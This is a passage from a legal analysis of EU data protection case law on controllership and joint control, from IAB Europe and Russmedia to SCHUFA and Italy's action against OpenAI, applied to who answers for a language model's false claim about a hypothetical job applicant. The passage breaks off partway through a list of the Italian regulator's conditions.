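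In *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024), the CJEU held that the string was personal data even though it contains no name. SCL's *CJEU issues ruling in IAB Europe referral about auctioning of personal data* explains that someone could combine the string with an identifier, such as the IP address of the visitor's device, to build a profile of the visitor and identify them.

The court also held that a body that sets a standard could be a joint controller with its members. IAB Europe itself summarises the reasoning in two steps. The association had its own interest in the processing, because it wanted companies to be able to trade advertising space online in compliance with data protection law. It also helped to determine the means, because its specifications were binding and a member that broke them risked suspension from the framework. The law reporter ICLR notes that the rules went beyond technical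 format and covered in detail how members had to store and distribute the consent data.

Once a website had recorded a visitor's preferences, other companies used them when deciding which adverts to show. According to SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF*, the CJEU held that the association was not a controller of those later operations unless it was shown to have influenced their purposes and means too.

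The Market Court applied the ruling on 14 May 2025. It annulled the regulator's decision on procedural grounds, but Freshfields' *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech and upholds sanctions* (2025) explains that the court then used its full jurisdiction to substitute its own decision, endorsing most of the regulator's findings. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) reports that the court confirmed the fine and held that the association was a joint controller for the processing of user preferences within the framework. The court rejected the regulator's finding that the association was also a joint controller for processing that takes place entirely within OpenRTB, the technical protocol for the auctions.

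Both sides welcomed the result. The regulator's litigation chamber stressed that the court had confirmed its view of the TC String and of IAB Europe's role. IAB Europe (2025) stressed that it was not jointly responsible for its members' own advertising. Both points are accurate because they concern different stages of the same system.

### Dividing the processing into stages

The four judgments support the working rule that a party is a controller of a stage of processing, such as collection, transmission or later use, if it actually influenced why and how that stage took place and did so for its own purposes. Two parties that both meet this test for a stage are joint controllers of it, but neither is automatically a controller of the next stage.

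| Party | How it influenced the processing | Its own purpose | What it was a controller of | Where its role ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirtschaftsakademie | Opened the page and chose categories of statistics | Better-targeted promotion | Processing of page visitors' data | The judgment drew no line between stages |
| Fashion ID | Installed the button | More visibility on Facebook | Collection and transmission | Facebook's use of the data after transmission |
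| Health centre | Commissioned the app and shaped its questions | Managing the pandemic | Processing through the app | Processing after release, if it had expressly objected beforehand |
| IAB Europe | Wrote and enforced binding rules | Lawful trade in advertising space | Processing of user preferences within the framework | Later advertising, unless it influenced that too |

Parties can be joint controllers without planning the processing together. In the Lithuanian case, the CJEU agreed with the EDPB that converging decisions can be enough. Their aims can also differ, as Fashion ID's and Facebook's did. But each party must independently meet the definition of a controller, so a company that makes processing possible without any purpose of its own is not a joint controller on this test.

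The rule does not specify how finely to divide the processing, and that choice can decide a case. The GDPR defines processing as any operation "or set of operations", so a court could treat the button, the transmission and Facebook's later use of the data as one set with a single commercial aim. In *Fashion ID* the judges separated them because the website operator's control ended when the data was transmitted. The division is less obvious when one company continues to influence an operation that another company runs.

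### Unequal responsibility and the Article 26 arrangement

Joint controllers need not be equally responsible. The CJEU first held in *Wirtschaftsakademie*, and repeated in the Lithuanian case, that parties may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, so a court or regulator must assess each one's responsibility in the circumstances. Regulators must also consider the degree of responsibility when setting fines. The Lithuanian authority fined the health centre four times as much as ITSS, though the CJEU did not rule on whether that ratio was right.

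The arrangement that Article 26 requires must settle, in particular, who responds when people exercise their rights, such as access or correction, and who provides the information that Articles 13 and 14 require. Article 14 covers data that the controller obtained from someone other than the person concerned. The parties need not allocate duties that EU or national law has already allocated. They may name a single contact point. The arrangement must reflect their real roles, so a company cannot satisfy a duty just by assigning it to a partner that is unable to perform it.

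With the Like button, the shop could agree to inform visitors before their data is sent to Facebook, and Facebook could agree to answer requests about the data it had received. With a language model, the parties would need to agree who investigates a disputed claim, who keeps the records needed to investigate it, and who must act if the model repeats it.

Companies that fail to make an arrangement can still be joint controllers, and the failure is itself a breach. The CJEU held in the Lithuanian case that making an arrangement is a duty of parties that are already joint controllers, not a condition for becoming joint controllers.

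The arrangement does not bind the person concerned, even when that person claims compensation. Under Article 82, each controller responsible for damage caused by the same processing is liable for all of it, and one that has paid in full can recover the others' shares from them. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A company with a small role may therefore have to pay a claimant in full, and unequal responsibility matters mostly for fines and for settling accounts between the companies.

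### The objection that almost everyone becomes a controller

The main criticism of these rulings is that they turn people into controllers for doing little more than enabling someone else's processing. Mondaq's *Are joint data control relationships now the norm rather than the exception* raised the question soon after *Wirtschaftsakademie*, noting that users of a platform could no longer assume that the platform alone was responsible for compliance. According to LexGO's *Owners of Facebook Fan Pages warned by EU Court of Justice*, several companies reacted by closing their fan pages, while others struggled to find a practical way to handle their new duties.

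A small business cannot negotiate Facebook's terms or inspect its systems, so it cannot easily tell visitors to its fan page what Facebook does with their data. Its only reliable means of control may be to close the page, which protects people from that page's cookies but doesn't change how Facebook treats visitors to other pages.

Michal Bobek, the Advocate General in *Fashion ID*, developed the criticism most fully. If making the processing possible were enough for joint control, he asked, why would the internet provider, or even the electricity company, not be a controller too? He also warned that when the law makes everyone responsible, nobody may be responsible in practice, because each party can blame another. He still proposed treating the shop as a joint controller with Facebook, EUbusiness reports. But he would have confined its responsibility to the operations for which it helped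 to decide the purposes and means, and the court adopted much the same limit.

The CJEU answers the criticism with the aim it had already relied on in *Google Spain*, the "effective and complete protection" of the people whose data are processed. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* it reasoned that joint responsibility helps protect a page's visitors more completely. A practical argument for this is that visitors deal with the page or the shop and may not know that Facebook is involved. The shop is also the only party that can warn visitors before their browsers contact Facebook.

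As a general principle, however, the aim of complete protection explains why the definition of controller is broad but does not set its limits, since every additional controller could be said to make protection more complete. The requirement that a controller have its own purpose limits the definition more. It excludes the electricity company, which has no interest in whether its customers transmit personal data. It excludes fewer commercial partners, because the court accepted a modest gain in publicity as Fashion ID's purpose, and most companies that add a component to their product expect some advantage from it.

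Responsibility can still be blurred after the stages have been separated. Joint control gives a person more companies to approach, but only one of them may have the technical means to solve the problem. Letting people complain to all of them works well only if the companies have agreed which one will act, and the Article 26 arrangement is supposed to ensure this. Wirtschaftsakademie's experience with non-negotiable terms suggests that the stronger company will usually write that arrangement.

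### A developer that sets a model's defaults

None of these cases decided whether the developer of a language model is a controller of the model's answers. Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads the Lithuanian judgment as the first in which the CJEU's Grand Chamber dealt with responsibility for personal data used by AI tools, although the judgment does not use the term "artificial intelligence". This reading is generous because the app recorded replies to set questions, and the court had no reason to consider a system that composes its own statements. However, the test of whether a party influences the processing of personal data for its own purposes is general enough to apply to such a system.

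A developer sets many defaults before anyone uses its model, such as whether the model answers questions about private individuals, how readily it declines to answer when it lacks information, and whether it checks the web first. These defaults make it harder for the developer than for IAB Europe to deny influence over the processing. The TC String recorded a visitor's choice, and other companies then decided which adverts to show, whereas a model's defaults still operate when it generates an answer and affect what the answer contains. A developer that trains its model to guess rather than decline has a tangible effect on how the model processes data about Ana Berg, even though it made that decision long before anyone typed her name.

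It is harder to show that the developer exerts this influence for its own purposes. A developer could compare itself to ITSS and argue that it only wants payment for a tool, while its customers decide what to use it for. But ITSS built one app to a client's wishes, and the client helped to write the questions. A developer of a general-purpose model chooses the defaults itself for a product offered to many customers, and it may have commercial reasons for its choices, such as avoiding refusals that would annoy users. In that respect it resembles IAB Europe, which wrote one set of rules for a whole industry because it had an interest in the result. Still, if an interest in selling a good product were always enough, nearly every software company would be a controller of its customers' data. A court would probably want a closer link between the developer's aims and the processing of data about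 people.

It also matters whether others can change the default. A setting that the developer imposes on everyone is comparable to IAB Europe's binding specifications. If a customer can adjust the setting, the customer's choice is also evidence of influence, as Wirtschaftsakademie's choice of statistics was. That may make the customer a joint controller, for instance when a business builds on another company's model. It does not stop the developer from being a controller, since Facebook remained the main controller while its customers picked from the options it had designed.

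A developer might try to limit its role by prohibiting certain uses, such as background checks on job applicants. The Lithuanian judgment gives this some support, because the health centre would not have been responsible if it had expressly objected before the app's release. The comparison is imperfect, since the centre had commissioned the app and the developer supplies the model. A prohibition that appears only in standard terms would also have little effect if the developer knowingly kept serving customers who ignored it, because the court looks at what the parties actually did.

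If the developer is a joint controller of the answers, its share of the responsibility should depend on what it can influence. It would be responsible for the model's tendency to invent facts about people, and for defaults that encourage this. It would not be responsible for a recruiter's decision to reject Ana Berg, because that is a later stage with its own purpose. In all four cases, the people whose data were involved had at least opened a website or used an app. Ana Berg had done neither, and neither had the woman in *Russmedia*, about whom a stranger published an advert on an online marketplace.

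## A marketplace that published a stranger's advert: Russmedia

On 1 August 2018 an unknown person placed an advert on publi24.ro, a Romanian classified-advertising site, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The advert gave her phone number and showed photographs from her social media account without her consent. Russmedia Digital, the site's owner, had not checked who the advertiser was. It removed the advert less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it, naming publi24.ro as the source, and their copies stayed online.

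The woman, whom the court documents call X, sued Russmedia, and her case reached the CJEU. In *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (C-492/23), the court's Grand Chamber held on 2 December 2025 that a company can be a controller of a false claim that it did not write and did not know to be false.

### Three Romanian courts and an Advocate General

The court of first instance in Cluj-Napoca awarded X 7,000 euros. It relied mostly on her personality rights (to her image, honour, reputation and private life), but also found that Russmedia had processed her data unlawfully. On appeal, the Specialised Court of Cluj ruled for Russmedia. It reasoned that the company had merely hosted the advert, had removed it quickly, and had no duty under Romanian e-commerce law to check what its users posted.

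X appealed again. The Cluj Court of Appeal set aside the second ruling because the Specialised Court had not examined the GDPR, and in June 2023 it referred the case to the CJEU. Earlier rulings on hosting companies had dealt with offers that could be recognised as illegal only after someone reported further facts. The Romanian judges noted, however, that this advert was manifestly unlawful from the start.

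In *Conclusions de l'avocat général*, Advocate General Szpunar (2025) proposed an answer that would have favoured Russmedia. He agreed with the European Commission that the company was only a processor of the data in the advert. The advertiser had decided which data to publish and why, in this case to hurt X. Russmedia probably did not know that a given advert contained personal data. It chose the layout and the technical set-up, but Szpunar regarded these as non-essential means, which a processor may decide.

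His proposal would have left X with only one controller of the data in the advert, a person nobody had identified. Russmedia would have had no duty to check whether the publication was lawful. He did, however, consider Russmedia the controller of its advertisers' own account data. According to the CJEU's *Electronic commerce and the GDPR* (2025), a press release on his opinion, the company therefore had to verify who its advertisers were.

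### Why Russmedia was a controller of text it did not write

Nobody disputed that the false advert contained personal data, and the court first held that a claim about someone's sex life remains sensitive data even if it is untrue. This goes further than *Nowak*, which did not involve an invented fact, and it strengthens the case for treating claims that an AI model invents about people as personal data.

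The court accepted that the advertiser had principally determined the purposes and means of publication. It then applied the test from the Lithuanian app case and asked whether Russmedia had also influenced the processing for its own purposes. Russmedia did not share the advertiser's malicious aim, but it had its own aim of making adverts available to internet users and exploiting those adverts commercially.

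The main evidence for that aim was the site's terms of use, which allowed Russmedia to copy, distribute, modify and translate adverts, transfer them to partners, and remove them at any time without giving a valid reason. The judges concluded that Russmedia did not publish adverts solely on its users' behalf, because reserving these rights was enough to show that it had its own interest in publication. Szpunar, by contrast, had argued that Russmedia would become a controller only once it used one of these rights, and only for that use.

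As for the means, the advert had reached the public only through Russmedia's site. An operator helps to determine the means if it sets the parameters for distributing adverts, decides how they look and how long they stay up, or organises the headings and the order in which they appear. By allowing anonymous adverts, Russmedia had also made it easier to publish people's data without their consent. Not having determined the content was no defence, because excluding Russmedia on that ground would undermine the broad definition of a controller.

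Lawyers disagree about which of these facts were necessary. Reed Smith thinks a platform with narrower terms is arguably not a controller. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that the court seems to have listed its criteria as alternatives, so any one of them might be enough. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), in *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026), says a platform normally acts in its own interest if it ranks posts by algorithms that serve its business. It also describes the rights that Facebook and YouTube reserve as similarly broad. But the clauses it quotes limit Facebook's licence to providing its products, and YouTube's to providing and improving its service. Russmedia's terms had no comparable limit, according to the Romanian court, so the two companies have some room to argue that their terms are different.

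### Checks before publication

Articles 24 and 25 of the GDPR require a controller to build suitable safeguards into its service from the design stage. The court held that an operator that knows, or ought to know, that users are liable to post adverts containing sensitive data must have measures in place to:

- identify those adverts before publishing them;
- verify whether the advertiser is the person whose sensitive data appear in the advert;
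- refuse the advert if the advertiser is someone else, unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception in Article 9 applies.

The identity check follows from the rule on consent. If X had posted the advert herself, that could have counted as explicit consent, but the site could not know whether she had without identifying the advertiser. The court added that joint controllers must agree how to divide their duties, which is impossible if one of them is anonymous to the other.

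Article 32, on security, also requires the operator to protect published adverts containing sensitive data against unlawful copying, but the court did not make this duty absolute. An operator has to consider the technical measures currently available for blocking copies, but the existence of a copy does not by itself prove that its measures were inadequate. The Romanian court had to assess Russmedia's measures. It also had to address whether Russmedia had itself passed the advert to the other sites, which nobody had established. If Russmedia had done so under distribution contracts, it would in principle be the sole controller of that transfer.

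These duties are much stricter than those of a search engine, which under *GC and Others* has to check a link to sensitive data only after a request. The judges did not explain the difference or mention the limit based on an operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A possible justification is that a marketplace receives each advert before publication and can still stop it, whereas a search engine finds pages that are already public.

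### The hosting exemption

Russmedia's best defence had been the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under Article 14, a company is not liable for information it stores for its users if it does not know the information is illegal and removes it promptly once it finds out. Article 15 prohibits member states from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), equivalent rules now appear in Articles 4 to 6 and 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

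The directive excludes questions covered by data protection law from its scope, while Article 2(4) of the GDPR leaves the directive's liability rules unaffected, so each law seems to let the other take priority. The court reconciled them by holding that a host can still rely on the exemption in other areas of law, but not against a breach of its own duties as a controller. Russmedia might therefore escape liability for the advert under personality law and still be liable for it under the GDPR.

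The Digital Services Act lacks the exclusion that the court relied on and states only that it applies without prejudice to the GDPR. Woods thinks it is unclear whether this changes the result, while the HmbBfDI expects that it will not, because the new exemptions are almost identical to the old ones. In the UK, the judgment is persuasive but not binding, and Woods points to *CG v Facebook*, an older Northern Irish case that suggests the hosting exemption could apply to data protection claims.

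A chatbot operator would have struggled to use this defence even before *Russmedia*, because the exemption covers information that a user provides and the company stores, not sentences that a model composes.

### Objections to the ruling

Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) called the judgment controversial because a platform can now be liable even if it removes illegal content promptly on notice. Vischer's *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025) replied that people who see the judgment as the end of the hosting exemption appear to have misunderstood the court's reasoning. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* found that the judgment consistently combined established principles and added no fundamentally new ones. Both replies describe the law fairly, but they do little to help a site that used to rely on complaints and must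 now check adverts in advance.

The objection about general monitoring is harder to answer, because a site may have to scan every advert to find the ones that contain sensitive data. Woods contrasts this with the more specific search involved in comparing uploads against a database of known illegal images. The court said that complying with the GDPR could not in any event amount to general monitoring, but did not explain further.

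Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether the checks are proportionate and feasible for smaller companies and for platforms with large numbers of adverts. Under the GDPR, cost and risk help determine which measures are appropriate. A site that sells only used tractors could also argue that it has no reason to expect sensitive data. But a small site that carries personal adverts can argue only about how to perform the checks, because the court did not exempt anyone on grounds of size.

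In *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ*, Heidrich fears that the ruling may lead to the end of anonymous communication online. The court's order was narrower. It required identity checks for adverts with sensitive data and did not require advertisers to publish their names to readers. However, the court's remark that joint controllers cannot be anonymous to each other is not limited to sensitive data. Applied literally, it could affect anyone who posts about another person on a platform that is a joint controller.

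*EuGH stärkt Betroffene digitaler Gewalt auf Online-Plattformen* (2025), a statement by the Deutscher Juristinnenbund, the German association of women lawyers, welcomed the ruling because victims of digital violence can now hold platforms directly responsible. The facts of the case support this view, since Russmedia responded to X's complaint about as fast as anyone could expect and was still too late to prevent the copies.

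### Hamburg's limits and the Künast case

On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg (HmbBfDI) and Berlin data protection authorities stressed in a joint statement, *EuGH-Urteil in der Rechtssache Russmedia* (2025), that a host can be responsible before it knows about unlawful content. The HmbBfDI's longer and more cautious 2026 paper extends the ruling to social media platforms that distribute personal content in their own interest, but rejects general duties to monitor posts or identify users.

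For profiles that companies or organisations use commercially, the authority requires platforms to take reasonable steps, which may include identifying the account holder, to prevent unlawful posts of sensitive data. For private users it normally requires no advance checks, because delays and wrongly blocked posts would restrict their freedom of expression. The CJEU did not draw this distinction, and a court could reject it.

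The authority takes a stricter view of what a platform must do after a complaint. It supports "notice and sweep", in which the platform removes the reported post and also takes reasonable measures against recognisable repeats. The CJEU had required advance checks even for violations that nobody had reported, so the authority reasons that a platform must do at least as much about a violation it already knows of. It would apply this to other serious violations, such as grave defamation, even if they involve no sensitive data. But it acknowledges that the court did not establish an individual right to prevent future posts.

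A pending German case may test this. Renate Künast, a Green politician, sued Meta over a fabricated quotation on Facebook that had her saying integration begins with Germans learning Turkish. According to the HmbBfDI, the dispute is over whether Meta has a notice-and-sweep duty on Facebook. In January 2024 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt ruled under personality law that Meta had to act against posts equivalent to one she had already reported. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suspended the next appeal to await the *Russmedia* ruling. *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) and *Löschung von Falschzitaten* (Brenneke, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the case was going to the CJEU.

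### What carries over to a chatbot

A company that offers a chatbot to the public has far more influence over the words than Russmedia had, because it selects or trains the model that generates them. If Russmedia could not avoid responsibility by showing that someone else had written the advert, a chatbot operator has an even weaker argument. To be a controller, though, the operator must still act for its own purposes. A company that runs a model strictly on a customer's instructions and reserves no rights over the conversations could argue that it resembles the processor Szpunar described.

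The advance checks are much harder to transfer:

| Duty of the marketplace | Closest equivalent for a chatbot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Find adverts with sensitive data | Screen each answer about a named person before displaying it | No fixed text exists until the model generates it, and the next answer may differ |
| Verify the advertiser's identity | Verify the user's identity | The user usually did not make the claim, so knowing who they are does not help |
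| Refuse without explicit consent | Decline to answer | Lawful answers, for example about a politician's party, would also disappear unless the filter allowed for other exceptions |
| Guard against copying | Limit sharing of the answer | The user can simply retype it |

The second difficulty is smaller when the falsehood comes from the user. Someone who tells a chatbot that Ana Berg is a fraudster and asks for a post about it acts much like Russmedia's advertiser, unlike a recruiter who asks an open question about her.

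The risk also differs. The court justified the advance checks partly by the fact that any internet user could read and copy an advert. A chatbot normally shows its answer to one person, although posts it publishes on a social network, as Grok does on X, are closer to adverts. An answer that only a recruiter reads can still keep Ana Berg from getting a job, but it's less likely to spread beyond anyone's control.

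The court's reasoning about design is easier to apply to chatbots. Russmedia had to plan for sensitive adverts because it knew or ought to have known that users might post them. Companies that offer chatbots likewise know that their models sometimes invent facts about people. They cannot review answers in advance, but they can test how often a model does this, train it to decline when it lacks information, and filter its answers. Notice and sweep could also work if a company can recognise the same false claim in different words. In an earlier case about Facebook posts, the CJEU held that national courts may order the removal of equivalent statements only if the platform does not have to make its own assessment of the differences. A filter for paraphrases of a fraud allegation could easily require such an assessment.

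The three advance checks concern the sensitive data listed in Article 9, such as health and sex life. It is unclear whether any of them would apply to a false fraud conviction, because Article 10 covers criminal convictions separately. The court's remark on accuracy is not limited to Article 9 data and may help Ana Berg more. The court held that joint controllers must be able to demonstrate that the personal data they publish are accurate. In *TU and RE*, by contrast, the people seeking delisting had to show that the articles were manifestly inaccurate. If the *Russmedia* rule applies to a chatbot's answers, the operator would have to produce evidence of the conviction, which it could not do if the model had invented it.

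## Information passed down a chain: the Belgian official journal and SCHUFA's credit scores

The CJEU held in *État belge v Autorité de protection des données* (2024) that a publisher can be a controller even when it has no choice about what it prints. The law required Belgium's official journal, the *Moniteur belge*, to print company documents exactly as it received them, whereas Russmedia could have refused the advert and had reserved wide rights over whatever its users posted.

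### A notary's mistake

In January 2019 the shareholders of a small Belgian company decided to reduce its capital. A notary prepared the extract that the law required the company to publish, and by mistake included the names of its two partners, the sums they had received and their bank account numbers. The notary lodged the extract with the registry of the companies court. The registry sent it to the official journal, which published it in February.

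The majority shareholder, acting through the notary, asked the Ministry of Justice, which runs the journal, to remove the passage because the law did not require its publication. The shareholder did not claim that the passage was false. The ministry refused, but offered to publish a new extract without the passage while leaving the original in place. Belgium's data protection authority, in its *Décision quant au fond 38/2021* (2021), ordered the ministry to grant the request. The state appealed, and the Brussels Court of Appeal referred the case to the CJEU.

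The Belgian government argued that the controller was the notary, who had drafted the document, or else the legislature, which had set the journal's duties. The journal had very little choice. According to Advocate General Medina (2023), in *Belgian State (Donnees traitees par un journal officiel)*, it had 15 days to publish an exact copy, and an official who caused a delay risked a claim for damages. The journal therefore did not check whether documents were accurate or contained more information than they should.

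### Why the journal was still a controller

The CJEU relied on a part of the definition that had played no role in the cases about Google or Facebook. Where EU or national law determines the purposes and means of processing, that law may also name the controller. Belgian law named no controller for the journal until a decree of June 2020 named the Ministry of Justice. But the court held that a law can choose the controller implicitly, if the choice follows with sufficient certainty from the tasks and powers the law gives a body. Belgian law had set the journal's purpose, which was to inform the public officially about company documents and make them enforceable against third parties. It had also set the means, which were the printed copies, the electronic copy and the website, and the journal alone carried out this work.

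Citing *Google Spain*, the court reasoned that excluding the journal because it could not check or change the text would defeat the aim of the broad definition of "controller".

Medina had reached the same result largely by ruling out the alternatives. If the notary were the only controller, nobody would be responsible for publishing the document online, because the notary could not intervene at that stage. Treating the legislature as the controller would leave people without effective protection. The journal was not a processor either, since no contract or law bound it to act on another body's behalf in the way Article 28 requires.

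She also considered that a body remains a controller even if national law prevents it from erasing data. A developer might similarly object that it cannot remove a single false claim from a model's weights. On Medina's reasoning, that difficulty would affect which remedy Ana Berg can get, but not who the controller is. However, her opinion does not bind any court, and the journal's obstacle was legal rather than technical.

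### When successive controllers become joint ones

The journal was responsible for digitizing the extract, publishing it, making it widely available and storing it. These operations came after the work of the notary and the registry and were technically different from it. The court divided the chain into stages, much as it had with the Like button.

National law makes successive controllers of the same data joint controllers if it links their operations through common purposes and means and determines what each is responsible for. The law may do this indirectly, but its rules must be explicit enough for a court to infer both. Without such a law, the journal alone was responsible for the operations the legislature had given it. The CJEU left the Brussels court to decide whether Belgian law met these conditions, and whether the passage had to be erased at all, given the GDPR's exceptions for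 legal obligations and archives.

Medina saw no joint control in this case because the notary had no control over what the journal did. In a footnote, she suggested that joint responsibility fits operations that cannot be separated into distinct steps. By that test, joint control would not fit the recruitment assistant's search supplier, which finds pages in a separate step before the model writes anything. The agency's instructions and the developer's model, however, produce the sentence about Ana Berg in a single operation, which supports joint control between those two companies if each also has its own purpose.

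AI companies will rarely become controllers by statute, because no law orders them to make statements about people. The more useful lesson from *État belge* is that whoever passes on a statement is not excused by having left it unchecked. If the agency forwards the assistant's summary to an employer, the employer becomes the controller of its own copy, and Ana Berg may have to pursue the claim about her from one company to the next. Article 19 of the GDPR helps her a little, because a controller that corrects or erases data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

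### A credit score as a decision

The notary's text reached readers unchanged, whereas SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes the statements it sends to banks and other business customers. For example, it produces a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan by assigning them to a group of people with similar characteristics and looking at how that group behaved.

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers decided whether to sign a contract.

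That argument concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank decided, neither rule applied to SCHUFA. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected the woman's complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case.

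As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody contested that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers. The harder question was whether the score itself was a decision. The CJEU read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" where the score was too low. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

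The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have to give an explanation, because it had not made the decision. The bank might have to give one, but it generally did not know how the agency had arrived at the score. The woman would then have a right to an explanation but no practical way to get it.

The ruling applied Article 22 and did not interpret the definition of a controller. The Wiesbaden court's question already described both SCHUFA and the lender as controllers, and the CJEU did not revisit the point. A developer that is only a processor would therefore not become a controller just because its customers rely heavily on what the model generates. The ruling helps people when a company that is already a controller argues that someone else made the harmful decision.

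### How much reliance is enough

Because the lender's behavior determines the result, later disputes have depended on evidence that the person concerned seldom has. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a German regional court eased this problem by presuming that when a business pays for an agency's scores, they decisively influence its decision unless someone proves otherwise.

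Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has been stricter. In June 2026 it repeated that a person can claim an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) only if there was an actual automated decision with significant effects, and that a mere possibility of harm is not enough (VwGH, 2026). The lower court had made no findings about any specific decision.

According to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the judgments in four cases about how much SCHUFA must explain and sent the cases back to Dresden on 21 October 2026. The test is whether the company's decision about the contract depended decisively on the score, according to Nicolas (2026) in *SCHUFA-Urteil*. The rulings attracted little attention because SCHUFA is already replacing its old scoring model. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"),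 thinks dismissing them as outdated is a mistake and warns that they set a dangerous course.

Ana Berg would find these requirements hard to meet. She would have to show that the agency had made a decision about her and that the assistant's answer was the main reason, but she knows only that the agency did not call her back. The Bayreuth presumption would help if courts extended it to businesses that pay for AI assessments of applicants, but it comes from a first-instance court's ruling on credit scores.

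### What an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The information the agency had given her suggested that her credit standing was very good, so it could not explain the refusal.

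The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the automated decision, and it set out what the controller must provide:

- It must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step.
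- For a credit profile, it may be enough to say how far different data about the person would have changed the result.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining it.
- A controller that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

National law may not set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access, as an Austrian provision did. The judgment also affected the dispute in Wiesbaden, where the administrative court then rejected the Hesse commissioner's view that SCHUFA's standard disclosures were sufficient, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

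The CJEU briefly noted in the judgment that the duty to inform people under Article 14 also covers personal data a controller generates itself, which could matter more for language models than the rules on explanations. If the agency is the controller of the sentence about Ana Berg, it would in principle have to tell her that it processes such data about her, without waiting for a request. Article 14 does not require it to repeat the sentence to her. The agency would find it difficult to invoke the exception for disproportionate effort, because it has her email address on her CV.

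UK courts may consider these three rulings but don't have to follow them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also replaced Article 22 in the UK with rules that are looser for decisions that do not use sensitive data.

### Ana Berg's conviction as a kind of score

Like a credit score, the claim that Ana Berg has a conviction for fraud is a computed statement about a person that someone else relies on. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. If the agency's recruiters reject nearly every applicant about whom the assistant raises a concern, then raising the concern could count as the decision, even though a recruiter sends the rejection. It probably would not if the recruiters first ask the applicant or check court records.

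The gap in explanations is also similar, because the agency cannot see why the model wrote the sentence and the developer may never learn of it. But SCHUFA had factors and weights that it preferred to keep secret, whereas a developer may not know why its model produced a particular claim. *Dun & Bradstreet* suggests varying the data as a partial answer. The agency could run the request again without the search results, or with another name on the same CV, and see whether the conviction disappears. It would need to have kept the original request and to repeat the test many times, because the model's answers vary between runs.

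The comparison fails mainly because the two systems have different purposes. SCHUFA calculates a score about an identified person so that businesses can decide whether to deal with that person, and it knows how they use the score. A general-purpose model answers whatever its users ask, including requests for recipes and computer code. Its developer may not know that anyone has asked about Ana Berg, so a court would find it much harder to say that the developer had made a decision about her. A credit score is also a probability, which someone can usually challenge only through the data or method behind it, while the model's statement that Berg has a conviction is a factual claim that she can show to be false. She can therefore rely on her right to correction under Article 16 without first proving that anyone made an automated decision.

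The agency is closer to SCHUFA than the developer is, because it set up the assistant to assess named applicants. It also rejects applicants itself, so it cannot attribute the decision to a customer further down the chain. The closest counterpart to SCHUFA would be a software company that builds a screening tool on another company's model and sells the tool's assessments to employers. Such a company knows why employers want the assessments, and if it is a controller, it could not avoid Article 22 just because the employers do the hiring.

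## Italy against OpenAI: which company answers, and to which regulator

SCHUFA's scores affected people through the banks that bought them. When OpenAI, a US company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, there was no such intermediary, because OpenAI had trained the model and also ran the chatbot. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could therefore easily identify OpenAI as the controller. It fined OpenAI €15 million, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because Ireland's regulator should have handled the case.

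### The emergency order and its conditions

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. Press reports about the bug led the Garante to investigate the whole service. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision in the case, lists its initial concerns that OpenAI had not properly informed people that it used their data, that it seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on that data, that ChatGPT's answers were not always true, and that nothing stopped young children from signing up.

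On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy for the time being. On 11 April the authority suspended that order on nine conditions, three of which expressly covered people who did not use ChatGPT. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it collected and used people's data for training, and what rights they had;
- offer an online tool for objecting to the use of data that it had obtained from third parties;
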